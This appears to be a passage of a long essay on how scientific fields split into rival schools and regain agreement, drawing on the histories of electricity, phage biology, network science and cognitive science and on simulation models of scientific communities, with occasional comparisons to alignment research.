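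Aepinus also made a Leyden jar with air instead of glass between the two conductors, which showed that glass did not have the special role Franklin had given it. Heilbron's *Aepinus, Franz Ulrich Theodosicus* describes the resulting book as one of the most original in the history of electricity, but few people read it at first because it was hard to find and most physicists did not know enough mathematics to follow it. Its ideas spread mainly through a later summary that left the mathematics out. A field can take a long time to notice an entrant's solution, even to a problem that everyone recognises, if the solution depends on skills the field lacks.

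### How Franklin won

Some of Franklin's support had little to do with the jar. The naturalist Buffon was feuding with Nollet's patron, Réaumur, and promoted a French translation of Franklin's book to embarrass him. In 1752 Buffon's allies set up an experiment outside Paris that confirmed Franklin's views about lightning. Heilbron points out in *Nollet, Jean-Antoine* that this success lent support to Franklin's theory of the jar, although the two were unrelated. Nollet himself had emphasised the likeness between lightning and electricity four years earlier. Ngo's complaint that alignment researchers agreed for bad reasons would also apply to some of Franklin's converts, even though their theory was the better one.

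Nollet replied with a book of counterexamples in 1753 and kept up his opposition in the Paris Academy until he died in 1770. By then his school was nearly gone, and Franklin reported that only Nollet and one pupil had remained. But Heilbron credits Nollet's attacks with forcing Franklin's followers to improve their system, and Aepinus's reforms were partly a response to these attacks. Nollet also publicised Robert Symmer's theory that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. This started research in Italy that led in 1775 to the electrophorus, a device for producing charge repeatedly. To explain it, Franklin's followers had to give up the last of the "electrical atmospheres" they had imagined around charged bodies. Feyerabend argued that a theory needs rivals to test it, and Nollet's school is a good example of such a rival, even though it lost.

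Symmer's two-fluid theory of electricity divided electricians for years. Kuhn says in a footnote that the division did little harm, because both sides soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish between one fluid and two. They went on using the same results.

Heilbron was Kuhn's student, and Kuhn based part of his account of the early schools on an unpublished paper of Heilbron's. Heilbron's later research supports Kuhn on the importance of the jar and the fate of Nollet's school, but not on a sharp change from confusion to normal science. His history, *Electricity in the 17th and 18th Centuries* (UC Press, 1979), follows the subject to the late eighteenth century, when physicists learned to measure electrical forces. *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians now see Franklin's work as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution.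 Wilson agrees that Heilbron's history is the dominant account, but thinks Heilbron treats the eighteenth century too much as a preparation for nineteenth-century science and assumes more continuity than there was. Whichever view is right, electricians were building on each other's results well before they agreed, and they went on correcting Franklin for decades afterwards.

### The phage group and its treaty

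Unlike electricity, biology was already an established discipline when a small number of physicists deliberately entered it in the 1930s. The best known is Max Delbrück, a German theorist who heard the physicist Niels Bohr lecture on light and life in 1932. Bohr suggested that biology might need a kind of explanation that complements physics, much as physicists need both waves and particles to describe light. Delbrück hoped that studying the gene closely would reveal a similar paradox, and perhaps new laws of physics.

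He moved to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 and met Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was already working with bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers had argued for two decades about what phages were. Félix d'Herelle thought they were parasites that multiply inside bacteria. Jules Bordet thought the bacteria themselves produced the agent that destroyed them, and in the 1930s the chemist John Northrop compared how phages form to how an enzyme forms.

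In *The Growth of Bacteriophage* (1939), Ellis and Delbrück described a simple way to study how phages multiply. They mixed phages with bacteria, gave the phages time to attach, then diluted the mixture heavily so that newly released phages would rarely meet another bacterium. They took samples at intervals, spread them on plates of bacteria, and counted the clear spots where phages had killed the cells. The count stayed level for about half an hour, then rose steeply as the infected cells burst. A physicist could learn the method quickly because it was mostly diluting and counting.

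Other people began studying phages, but each laboratory tended to use its own viruses and bacteria. If two laboratories got different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or the viruses behaved differently. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, and on one strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, strain B, grown under standard conditions. This informal agreement became known as the phage treaty.

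The treaty did not require anyone to accept a theory. Researchers could follow it whether they shared Delbrück's hopes for new physics or thought them silly. It was less than a paradigm in Kuhn's sense because it did not supply a solved problem for others to imitate, although the growth experiment partly filled that role. But it let each laboratory check and use the others' numbers, so it addressed fragmentation directly without reducing the diversity of views.

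In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. It ran every year for about 25 years and taught physicists, chemists and biologists the same techniques on the same organisms. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, took it in 1947. Seymour Benzer, who had been working on semiconductors, took it in 1948 and went on to map the inside of a single gene in phage T4. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used T2, another of the treaty phages, to study what a virus puts into a cell. They labelled the DNA of some phages with radioactive phosphorus and the protein of others with radioactive sulphur, let them infect bacteria, and used a kitchen blender to shake off what stayed outside. Most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria while most of the sulphur had stayed outside, which suggested that DNA carries the genetic instructions.

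The choice of organisms excluded lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant in a bacterium and passes to its descendants. The seven treaty phages all kill the cells they infect, so Delbrück, who was sceptical about lysogeny, and his colleagues could not have found it in them. André Lwoff demonstrated it convincingly in Paris around 1950 with a different bacterium. At about the same time, Esther Lederberg discovered a dormant phage, lambda, in another strain of *E. coli*. Benzer then drew on both lines of work, because his method of mapping the gene depended on mutants of T4 that grow on strain B but fail on bacteria carrying lambda. So the field gained from having people outside the treaty, although the people inside it made faster progress by keeping to it.

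Historians disagree about how much all this contributed to molecular biology. The heroic account comes largely from the group itself, in *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), a collection of essays that John Cairns, Gunther Stent and James Watson edited for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. John Kendrew, who had won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of a protein, objected in a 1967 review that the book neglected the British crystallographers, who had been using X-rays to study the structure of large biological molecules since the 1930s and had as good a claim to have started the subject. The discovery of the double helix in 1953 drew on both traditions. Watson had trained with the phage group, and he and Francis Crick also depended on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin and others at King's College London.

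Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, medical researchers at the Rockefeller Institute, produced strong evidence about DNA before the group did. In 1944 they showed that DNA could transfer an inherited trait from one strain of pneumococcus to another. They used biochemistry and bacteriology, and no physicists were in charge of the work.

Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), puts more weight on the Rockefeller Foundation, which spent heavily on bringing the methods of physics and chemistry into biology and especially supported Caltech. Evelyn Fox Keller argues in *Physics and the Emergence of Molecular Biology* (1990) that physics gave the new field social authority as well as ideas. On either account, Delbrück arrived as part of a movement with money and prestige. He never found the new laws of physics he was looking for, but he gave biology a simple system to study,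 an insistence on quantitative results and an unusual talent for getting people to work on the same thing.

Soares said he could not reproduce this last contribution in alignment. Delbrück had an easier task, because he asked people to work on the same viruses, not to share a view of the problem. The closest equivalent in another field would be an agreement to use the same experimental materials, which rival leaders could accept without giving up their own agendas.

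### Physicists discover social networks

Physicists came to the study of networks in larger numbers and with no treaty. Sociologists and anthropologists had already studied networks for decades. In the 1930s Jacob Moreno drew diagrams of who liked whom in schools and institutions. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people in the Midwest to get a letter to a stranger in Massachusetts by passing it only to acquaintances, and the letters that arrived had gone through about five intermediaries. By the end of the 1970s the field had an association, a journal called *Social Networks* and a body of mathematical methods.

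In *The Development of Social Network Analysis* (2004), Linton Freeman recounts that this community had itself formed from separate groups. Several had begun studying networks between the 1930s and the 1960s, often without knowing about the others. Shared meetings and computer programs helped them merge during the 1970s, so the sociologists had already overcome one division before the physicists appeared.

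The new round began in 1998, when Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, who worked on applied mathematics at Cornell, published *Collective Dynamics of 'Small-World' Networks*. They started with a ring of points, each linked to its nearest neighbours. In such a ring, two neighbours of the same point are usually linked to each other, but it takes many steps to reach the far side. Watts and Strogatz then moved a small share of the links to random destinations. A few of these shortcuts made the typical distance between two points very short, while most neighbours of the same point remained linked to each other. They found the same combination in a network of film actors, a power grid and the nervous system of a worm. The actor network linked people who had appeared in a film together, and the average distance between its more than 200,000 members was under four steps.

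The next year the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed an explanation for why many networks have a few points with a huge number of links. They assumed that a network grows and that new points tend to link to points that already have many links. The number of points with *k* links then falls roughly as 1/*k*³, so very well-connected points are rare but much more common than they would be if links were placed at random. Barabási and Albert had rediscovered essentially the same mechanism that Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science trained as a physicist, published in 1976 for citations between scientific papers.

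Social network analysts noticed that the newcomers did not know their work. Freeman went through publications on the small-world problem and recorded who cited whom. Physicists and social scientists mainly cited others in their own group, with few citations between the groups. In 2004 the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, who had devised one of the standard measures of a person's importance in a network, published a review in *Social Networks* titled *The Invasion of the Physicists*.

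The field had clearly fragmented, but the two communities did not stay as separate as they had been. When Freeman returned to the subject in a 2011 chapter, he found growing contact between them. Some physicists were building on earlier research on social networks. In 2002 the physicists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published a popular method for finding tightly knit groups in a network, which repeatedly removes the link that lies on the largest number of shortest paths. That number extends a measure Freeman had introduced in 1977, and they tested the method on an anthropologist's record of friendships in a karate club that had split in two. In 2011 Brian Karrer and Newman improved another method for finding groups, which statisticians and social scientists had first published in *Social Networks* in 1983. Watts had gone further and joined a sociology department.

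Freeman was not neutral, since he had helped found the older community, had edited its journal, and had his own work to defend. Citations are also an imperfect measure of contact, because researchers may not cite everything they read or use everything they cite. But the methods themselves confirm the later borrowing, and the clear duplication of Price's work is evidence of an early separation that doesn't depend on Freeman's count.

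It is harder to tell whether the physicists improved the subject. They brought large datasets, fast algorithms and much attention, but one of their most famous claims has not held up well. In *Scale-Free Networks Are Rare*, Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset (2019) tested nearly a thousand networks for the pattern that Barabási and Albert had emphasised, and found the strongest level of evidence for it in only 4 per cent. Other network scientists replied that the test was too strict, because no real network matches an idealised formula exactly. Both sides of this dispute use the same data and statistical tools, and Clauset himself trained in computer science and physics, so the dispute is no longer between insiders and outsiders.

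No single achievement reconciled the two communities, and they never fully merged. Many sociologists still want to explain what particular people do, while many physicists look for patterns that hold for networks of every kind. But they share methods, which has been enough for each group to use some of the other's work.

### Cognitive science and the missing centre

The founders of cognitive science wanted to study the mind by combining existing disciplines, so in a sense everyone who joined was an outsider. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation, which paid for much of the field's early growth, drew the field as a hexagon with philosophy, linguistics, anthropology, neuroscience, computer science and psychology at the corners. The shared idea was that thinking is a kind of computation. The journal *Cognitive Science* began in 1977, and a society followed in 1979.

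Four decades later, Rafael Núñez and colleagues (2019) asked in *What Happened to Cognitive Science?* whether the corners had ever joined up. Núñez works at the University of California, San Diego, which has one of the field's oldest departments. He and his colleagues chose four indicators:

- the disciplines of the authors who published in *Cognitive Science*;
- the disciplines of the journals connected to it by citations;
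- the subjects in which the teaching staff of cognitive science departments had taken their doctorates;
- the courses that universities required of undergraduates studying cognitive science.

Publication measures showed that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science. The field's teachers also came unevenly from the six disciplines, and anthropology had almost vanished. Universities disagreed about what students should know, so two cognitive science graduates might have taken very different courses, whereas physics students learn mechanics and electromagnetism almost anywhere. Núñez and colleagues concluded that the disciplines had failed to become one coherent field.

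The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published a set of replies the same year. Dedre Gentner, a psychologist, argued in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* that a variety of methods and theories suits the subject, and that the field has not failed because this variety persists. Richard Cooper suggested that the field contains several research traditions, which can each be productive without sharing a core. Andrea Bender, who works between psychology and anthropology, also defended diversity, but she considered the near-disappearance of anthropology from the field a loss.

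Robert Goldstone conceded more in *Becoming Cognitive Science*, accepting that the field has no set of uncontested assumptions and that psychology may yet absorb it. But he argued that cognitive science has succeeded in another way, by creating deep connections between pairs of disciplines. He also thought that challenges to the idea of the mind as a computer had strengthened the field, because they made researchers pay attention to the body and its surroundings. Núñez and colleagues answered the commentaries in 2020 and stood by their conclusion.

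Núñez and colleagues judged the field by its founders' stated goal, an integrated science, and asked whether one had appeared. Their critics mostly defended a different goal, so the replies do not refute the central finding. But the indicators classify people by department and journal, so they can miss work that crosses disciplines under a single label. The revival of neural networks in the 1980s is an example. David Rumelhart and James McClelland were psychologists, and Geoffrey Hinton had studied psychology before taking a doctorate in artificial intelligence. Their work at San Diego and elsewhere became part of the basis of modern AI, and much of its later development appeared at computer science conferences, not in the journal that Núñez and colleagues examined.

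The disciplines remained divided despite that success. Researchers who thought the mind works by applying rules to symbols attacked the neural network models, and the argument went on for decades. Cognitive science made some cumulative progress but came little closer to the shared picture of the mind that its founders had promised and that Kuhn would have looked for.

### The physicist biologists forgot

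Like Delbrück, Nicolas Rashevsky was a physicist who entered biology in the 1930s. At the University of Chicago, he set out to build a mathematical biology modelled on theoretical physics. In 1934 he presented a model of cell division at Cold Spring Harbor, where Delbrück later taught his course. The model treated the cell as an ideal sphere, and biologists in the audience objected that most cells are not spheres. Rashevsky went on to found a journal, train students, and create a school that most experimental biologists ignored.

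Rashevsky rarely appears in accounts of how physicists transformed biology. Outsiders seem to create isolated schools if we judge by him, and common standards if we judge by Delbrück. The two men's effects differed partly because Delbrück did experiments that biologists could repeat, but we know to look for that difference only because we already know which of them succeeded. Historians have written far more about groups that became famous, and those groups often wrote the first histories themselves, as Delbrück's colleagues did. Kuhn likewise picked electricity because it illustrated his argument. Nobody has a list of all the physicists who moved into another subject, found nothing and returned to physics.

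Even Rashevsky's failure looks less complete when his journal's influence on other fields is counted. In 1943 it published Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of the brain as a network of logical switches, which became a founding document for neural networks and cognitive science. In 1951 it published an early mathematical study of random networks by Ray Solomonoff and Anatol Rapoport, nearly half a century before the physicists took up the subject. A review of mathematical biology in 1950 could not have counted either paper as a benefit of letting in Rashevsky, a physicist.

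We also cannot compare any of these fields with a version of itself that outsiders never entered. Avery's group shows that biologists could get to DNA without Delbrück, but not how quickly they would have worked out what it does. Social network analysts might have developed the physicists' methods themselves once the internet supplied large datasets and computers became cheap. Those datasets also helped attract the physicists, so it is hard to separate the physicists' effect on the field from the effect of what attracted them. Molecular biology presents the same difficulty, because the Rockefeller Foundation paid for new people and new equipment together.

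## Mathematical models of schools and diversity

Researchers can't rerun history, but they can simulate an imaginary scientific field thousands of times, changing only the number of schools or the amount of contact between scientists, and count how often the field finds the right answer. The simulated scientists follow a few simple rules, and none of the models below tests whether real scientists behave that way. The models are still useful because a modeller has to state exactly how schools are supposed to do harm or good.

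Soares's leaders followed separate 30-year paths and never influenced one another. Most of the models in this section are about influence, and their implications conflict. In some, a field that splits into schools gets stuck far from the truth, and more contact would fix this. In others, scientists in close contact agree too early on the wrong answer, and the field does better if some of them keep disagreeing.

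### When schools keep a field from the truth

Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015) began *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* with an observation close to Kuhn's. Sociology and psychology are divided into schools and seem to progress slowly, while physics is more united and seems to progress quickly. They asked whether division causes slow progress, slow progress causes division, or something else causes both.

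Their simulated discipline has 100 scientists and one research question. Every possible answer is a point on a flat surface, with the true answer at the centre. Each scientist starts at a random point in a square around the truth, with sides of length 1, and has an *approach*, meaning a direction and speed of travel. Three things move the scientist at each step:

- a pull towards the truth, which stands for the results of research and is stronger the further away the scientist is;
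- the scientist's own approach, which shifts towards the average approach of everyone within a distance *R*;
- random noise, which stands for measurement errors and other accidents.

A scientist at position *x* moves by (*h* − *x*)/τ + *v* + noise, where *h* is the truth, *v* is the scientist's approach, and a larger τ means a weaker pull toward *h*. The approach then becomes (1 − α)*v* + α*v̄*, where *v̄* is the average approach of scientists within distance *R* and α is the strength of influence.

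Without noise, a scientist who ignores everyone stops where the pull cancels the approach, at a distance from the truth of τ times the speed. If τ is 1 and the speed is 0.3, that distance is 0.3. But if two scientists with equal and opposite approaches influence each other, their average approach is zero, and the pull takes both of them to the truth. The average of *m* random approaches is roughly 1/√*m* as large as a typical one, so a school of four should stop about half as far away as a loner, and a united field of 100 about a tenth as far. Schools do harm in this model mainly because they are small, so fewer errors cancel out within each school than would across the whole field.

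Balietti and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with different values of *R*. When *R* was at least 0.15, the scientists almost always agreed on an answer close to the truth. When it was smaller, they formed separate clusters, and on average these stopped well short of the truth. When *R* was small, the number of clusters also depended on the strength of influence. At *R* = 0.03, it averaged 30.2 when influence was very weak (α = 0.01) and 15.9 when it was stronger (α = 0.1). Random changes of direction also reduced the number of clusters, because wandering clusters sometimes met and merged.

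In these runs, schools and slow progress go together, but a small *R* might cause each separately. To check, Balietti and colleagues measured how strongly *R* predicted the distance from the truth, then measured it again after controlling for the number of clusters. The coefficient fell from 0.054 to 0.004, and they calculated that 92.4 per cent of *R*'s effect on progress operated through fragmentation. This share depends on which runs they included. The simulated field changes abruptly from many clusters to one as *R* increases, and when they kept only runs with *R* no greater than 0.1, the share fell to 69.5 per cent.

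They also tested cause and effect by varying how the field started. They put the scientists into between one and fifteen clusters and timed how long 75 per cent of them took to get within 0.05 of the truth. Fields with more clusters took much longer when *R* was 0.03, but only a little longer when it was 0.3. Starting the field nearer the truth had almost no effect on how many clusters it had later. They concluded that fragmentation slows progress, but that progress does not reduce fragmentation.

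The second half of that conclusion fits badly with the history of electricity, where Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar helped draw away Nollet's followers. But the simulation could not have produced such a shift. All the clusters started equally far from the truth, so no school had a better answer than its rivals, and the simulated scientists could not have recognized a better school even if there had been one. The model therefore leaves out the process by which Kuhn thought a paradigm wins, in which one group's success attracts people from the others.

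Clusters cause delay, with one exception. When *R* was 0.03, a field that began as a single cluster took longer to bring every scientist to the truth than a field that began as two to five clusters. Noise pushes a few scientists out of their cluster, and once they are more than 0.03 from everyone else, nobody influences them. They may drift into another cluster if there is one nearby, so even in this model a second school has a use.

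Several of the assumptions favour agreement, which Balietti and colleagues partly acknowledge in their list of changes for future work. The model has a single right answer, and the scientists' first views are spread evenly around it, so their average is close to the truth before they do any research. The scientists who are most wrong also get the strongest correction. In one run with a much weaker pull and a large *R*, the scientists still came to agree, but on an answer far from the truth.

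### Twenty chemists and one molecule

Twenty-five years earlier, the philosopher Philip Kitcher had worried about agreement of that kind. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build models. Everyone knows that X-rays are more promising, so each chemist sensibly uses them. But that leaves nobody building models, so the group never finds the answer if model-building is the only method that would work.

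Kitcher calculates how they should divide the work. Let *p*₁ be the chance that X-rays would succeed with unlimited staff, and *p*₂ the same for models. With only *n* people, a method's chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and *k* sets how quickly. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* chemists in all, the best number to put on X-rays is

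*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and the two methods have a 50 and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with unlimited staff. The formula gives 11.3.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| 11 | 9 | 69.5% |

The last nine chemists would add less than 5 percentage points to the chance that X-rays succeed, but they would add 25 points by building models. If there were only two chemists, both should use X-rays, so a field has more reason to spread its researchers across methods as it grows.

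The middle row shows how the chemists divide between the methods if all they want is a prize for being first. Each chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a chance of about 2.5 per cent, while a lone model-builder would have 5.4 per cent. Chemists therefore switch until 14 are left on X-rays, when nobody gains by moving. In this example, the group does nearly as well as it would with perfect planning, and much better than if everyone chose the most promising method.

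That works because the first person to try a neglected method achieves a lot. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose each method needs seven people to reach its full promise and the first few make little headway. By Kitcher's formula, a lone model-builder has a 1.7 per cent chance of the prize, which is worse than the chance from not switching, so nobody switches and the field's chance of success stays at 50 per cent. If two chemists switch together, each has a 3.0 per cent chance. Others then have reason to follow, and the field settles at 13 and 7 with an 80 per cent chance of success. Kitcher thought powerful laboratory heads could be useful because their students move when they do.

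Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if they were being unreasonable at the time.

The example makes the demanding assumption that the chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, reports on a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's model and a later one by Michael Strevens, and got qualitatively different behaviour. Real researchers also find it hard to change methods, so *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) stresses planned training and recruitment. If an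 X-ray specialist can't easily become a model-builder, a field that wants more model-builders has to train or recruit new people.

### Bad luck that everyone hears about

Kitcher's chemists recognise the right structure as soon as they see it, but in many fields evidence arrives slowly and some of it is misleading. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the example of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the field settled on acid as the cause. The study was flawed, but the bacterial explanation stayed out of favour until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

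Zollman published a model of such mistakes in 2007 and extended it in 2010. In the model, scientists choose between two methods, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time, but not that B, a new method, succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of B and uses whichever method looks better. They then use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, to revise their opinion of B. The evidence includes their neighbours' results in a communication network. Everyone reports honestly and reads the results correctly.

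Using A produces no evidence about B, so if everyone wrongly comes to prefer A, the mistake is permanent.

In the 2007 version the scientists think B's success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, and each uses the chosen method 1,000 times per round. The difference is so small that, even when B is better, about 46 per cent of its batches contain more failures than successes. A scientist who is 52 per cent sure that B is better and then sees 480 successes and 520 failures becomes, by Bayes's rule, 48 per cent sure and goes back to A. About one batch in ten is at least this bad. If everyone sees such a batch, all the scientists who only slightly favoured B drop it at the same time. If the scientists stand in a ring and each hears only from the two on either side, most of them never see the bad batch. They go on testing B, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

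Zollman found that fields whose scientists had little contact took longer to agree but were more often right. The 2010 paper attributes this to *transient diversity*, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested and then gives way to agreement. A field can also get it from scientists who start with extreme opinions, because they need a lot of evidence before they switch. Little contact and extreme opinions each help alone, but together they do harm because they "make the diversity too stable" (Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). Scientists who are hard to persuade then hear little that could persuade them, and some are still using the worse method when the simulation ends after 10,000 rounds.

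To find out how often less contact helps, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the 2007 model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They compared a ring with a network in which everyone hears from everyone. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when B succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. At that rate, only about 5 per cent of batches contain more failures than successes, so scientists have few misleading results to share.

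Large fields gain even less from having fewer connections. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original tiny difference, the fully connected field found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the ring did so in every run. But the connected field took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Few people would accept that delay for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model. They think the effect is confined to hard problems, where a small number of researchers have little data and the rival theories perform almost equally well. Nobody knows which real fields are like that. They point out that restricting contact is a strange remedy for a shortage of evidence. Stubborn researchers, researchers who sometimes try the method they think is worse, or stricter standards for how much data settles a question could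 each keep B under test without hiding anyone's results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, when scientists tried the method they thought was worse often enough, the fully connected field did better than the ring.

What helps the field in Zollman's model is therefore diversity, which it can have without fragmentation.

### Scientists who distrust each other

Scientists who read the same results may not all believe them. For decades doctors have disagreed about whether Lyme disease, a bacterial infection carried by ticks, can survive a short course of antibiotics, and whether long courses help patients who remain ill. Both camps want to help the patients and can read the same articles. But most doctors regard the specialists who treat "chronic Lyme" as quacks, while those specialists suspect their critics of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific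 Polarization*, based a simulation on this dispute.

The scientists in this model choose between A and B as Zollman's do, but give less weight to results from people whose opinions differ from their own. Let *d* be the difference between two scientists' opinions and *m* a number that sets how quickly trust falls as *d* grows. In the simplest version, a scientist's opinion changes by only a fraction 1 − *dm* of what full trust would justify, and does not change at all if *dm* is 1 or more. For example, if *m* = 2 and a scientist gives B a 30 per cent chance of being better, good results from a colleague at 60 per cent will have 40 per cent of their full effect, while the same results from a colleague at 80 per cent will have none.

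Over time the people who use B see it work and become nearly certain. If *m* is 2, anyone still below 50 per cent by then is too far from their view to listen to them. Such a person does not use B either, so has no evidence of their own, and the split is permanent. If *m* is 1.5, this happens only to people below about 33 per cent. If *m* is 1 or less, no two people are ever far enough apart to ignore each other completely, and the field does not polarise. O'Connor and Weatherall found that distrust usually made the field's beliefs less accurate, even though everyone shared every result and wanted the truth.

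A larger community is also more likely to polarise, because it is more likely to start with some strong sceptics. In the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, by contrast, a larger community was safer. So whether recruiting more people helps may depend on whether they trust each other's results.

Schools in Kuhn's sense disagree about several things at once, so *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) gives its simulated scientists more than one question to work on. Distrust again divided the community, this time into factions whose members held similar opinions across the questions. Of all these simulated groups, the factions look most like Kuhn's early schools, although distrust holds them together instead of a shared metaphysics.

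### Why the models clash

The distance at which O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists stop listening, 1/*m*, plays much the same role as the radius *R* in the model by Balietti and colleagues. In both models, a field splits if scientists listen only to those who nearly agree with them. But in the model by Balietti and colleagues, the pull towards the truth acts on all 100 scientists at every step, whatever they believe. In Zollman's model and those built on it, a scientist who gives up on B stops producing evidence about B, so scientists can settle on the wrong answer and never find out. This makes early agreement much more dangerous in these models.

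O'Connor and Weatherall discuss an older model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause that leads to the same conclusion. In this model, scientists average their opinions with those of people who roughly agree with them. If all of them feel even a slight pull towards the truth, they all reach it eventually.

The two kinds of model hardly conflict when the evidence is strong. In the model by Balietti and colleagues, a strong pull toward the truth leads to fewer clusters and faster progress, and in Zollman's model, scientists find B in any network if its advantage is clear. The models conflict on hard problems because, when evidence is weak, the outcome depends more on how scientists influence each other. Hearing from more people helps if their errors cancel out, as in the model by Balietti and colleagues, but hearing from fewer is safer if one person's bad luck can make everyone stop looking.

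Models also differ in what scientists pass on to each other. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compares three kinds of communication. In its model, ten scientists try to judge whether a hypothesis is true, and each receives one new piece of evidence in each of 100 rounds. In one version they share the evidence itself, in another they average their degrees of belief, and in a third they report only "yes" or "no". In a fourth version they do not communicate.

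When all the scientists read the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best and averaging came next. Reporting yes or no was worse than sharing nothing, because a few early mistakes could start a run of repeated verdicts that outweighed the evidence. Assaad then made the scientists biased, so that some counted every result as slightly more favourable to the hypothesis than it was, and others as slightly less. With these biases, averaging worked best, and on hard problems sharing evidence was worse than sharing nothing.

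This is because only 51 per cent of results favour the truth on the hardest problem. With biases of the size Assaad used, nearly half the scientists misread those results badly enough that more evidence takes them further from the truth. When 60 per cent of results favour the truth, only about one in ten scientists misread them that badly. Sharing evidence gets the scientists who misread it to the wrong answer faster. So if two schools interpret the same experiment differently, as alignment researchers do with successes on weaker AI systems, more data may not lead them to agree.

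Assaad concludes that some form of communication is generally helpful. This does not refute Zollman, because Assaad's scientists receive evidence about the hypothesis every round, whatever they believe. They can't get stuck by abandoning the better option, as Zollman's scientists can.

All these models also give scientists a fixed question with known options or a steady pull towards the answer. Other modellers treat research as a search of a landscape where better strategies sit higher and there may be many peaks. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses such a landscape, in which a strategy is a list of choices and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. Suppose, for example, that an old theory with old instruments scores 0.6, changing only the theory gives 0.3, changing only the instruments gives 0.4, and changing both gives 1. A scientist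 who makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 0.6. Scientists in the 2026 model can also copy their most successful neighbour, which spreads good strategies but can leave everyone on the same minor peak.

Jingyi Wu's *Better than Best* reports that scientists who copy a randomly chosen strategy better than their own can outperform scientists who always copy the best one. The first group keeps a variety of strategies in use for longer. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a mixture of ways of learning helped a simulated community only when its problem was hard enough. Zollman's effect also depends on the difficulty of the problem.

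In another recent model, from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers learn from one another as well as producing new knowledge. Restricting whom they could learn from left the estimated speed of progress unchanged, but networks may still matter in small fields like Zollman's, where bad luck makes contact risky. The estimate leaves out this risk because it treats each researcher as a very large group of researchers, and bad luck averages out in a large group.

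### Keeping variety without cutting contact

In 2023 Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor, who helped build several of these models, compared the ways simulated fields had maintained diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms, including individual inertia, errors in communication and sparse networks, can improve a group's eventual answer in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group is still deciding. Because a mechanism that works in a simulation may be impractical or unjust in a university, Wu and O'Connor also judged each one on those grounds.

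| What keeps variety going | Why it works in the models | Wu and O'Connor's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication | A misleading result reaches fewer people | Avoid as a general policy |
| Stubbornness or mild bias towards one's own view | People go on testing options that look worse | Do not promote it |
| One group ignores another's work | The group that ignores others has less evidence and explores for longer | Try to end it, and promote the neglected work |
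| Companies keep results secret | Everyone else has less evidence and explores for longer | Require companies to share, perhaps after a delay |
| Mixed social groups | People conform less, and mild distrust slows agreement | Recruit more widely, but do not encourage distrust |
| Money for unpopular research | Some people are paid to test options that look worse | Use it, especially on hard problems |

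They allow exceptions on communication. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope, the project that photographed a black hole, made their images separately before comparing them. The images were similar, and because no team could have copied another's mistake, the similarity was good evidence that the images were right. The separation was temporary, and all the teams were working on the same question.

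Wu and O'Connor mainly recommend that funders do the coordinating. Funders could give most of their money to the approaches that look best and a smaller amount to others, with extra protection for people whose careers suffer because they took on unpromising work. When experts disagree about which approaches are promising, as they often do, Wu and O'Connor suggest a lottery among acceptable proposals, perhaps weighted towards the favourites.

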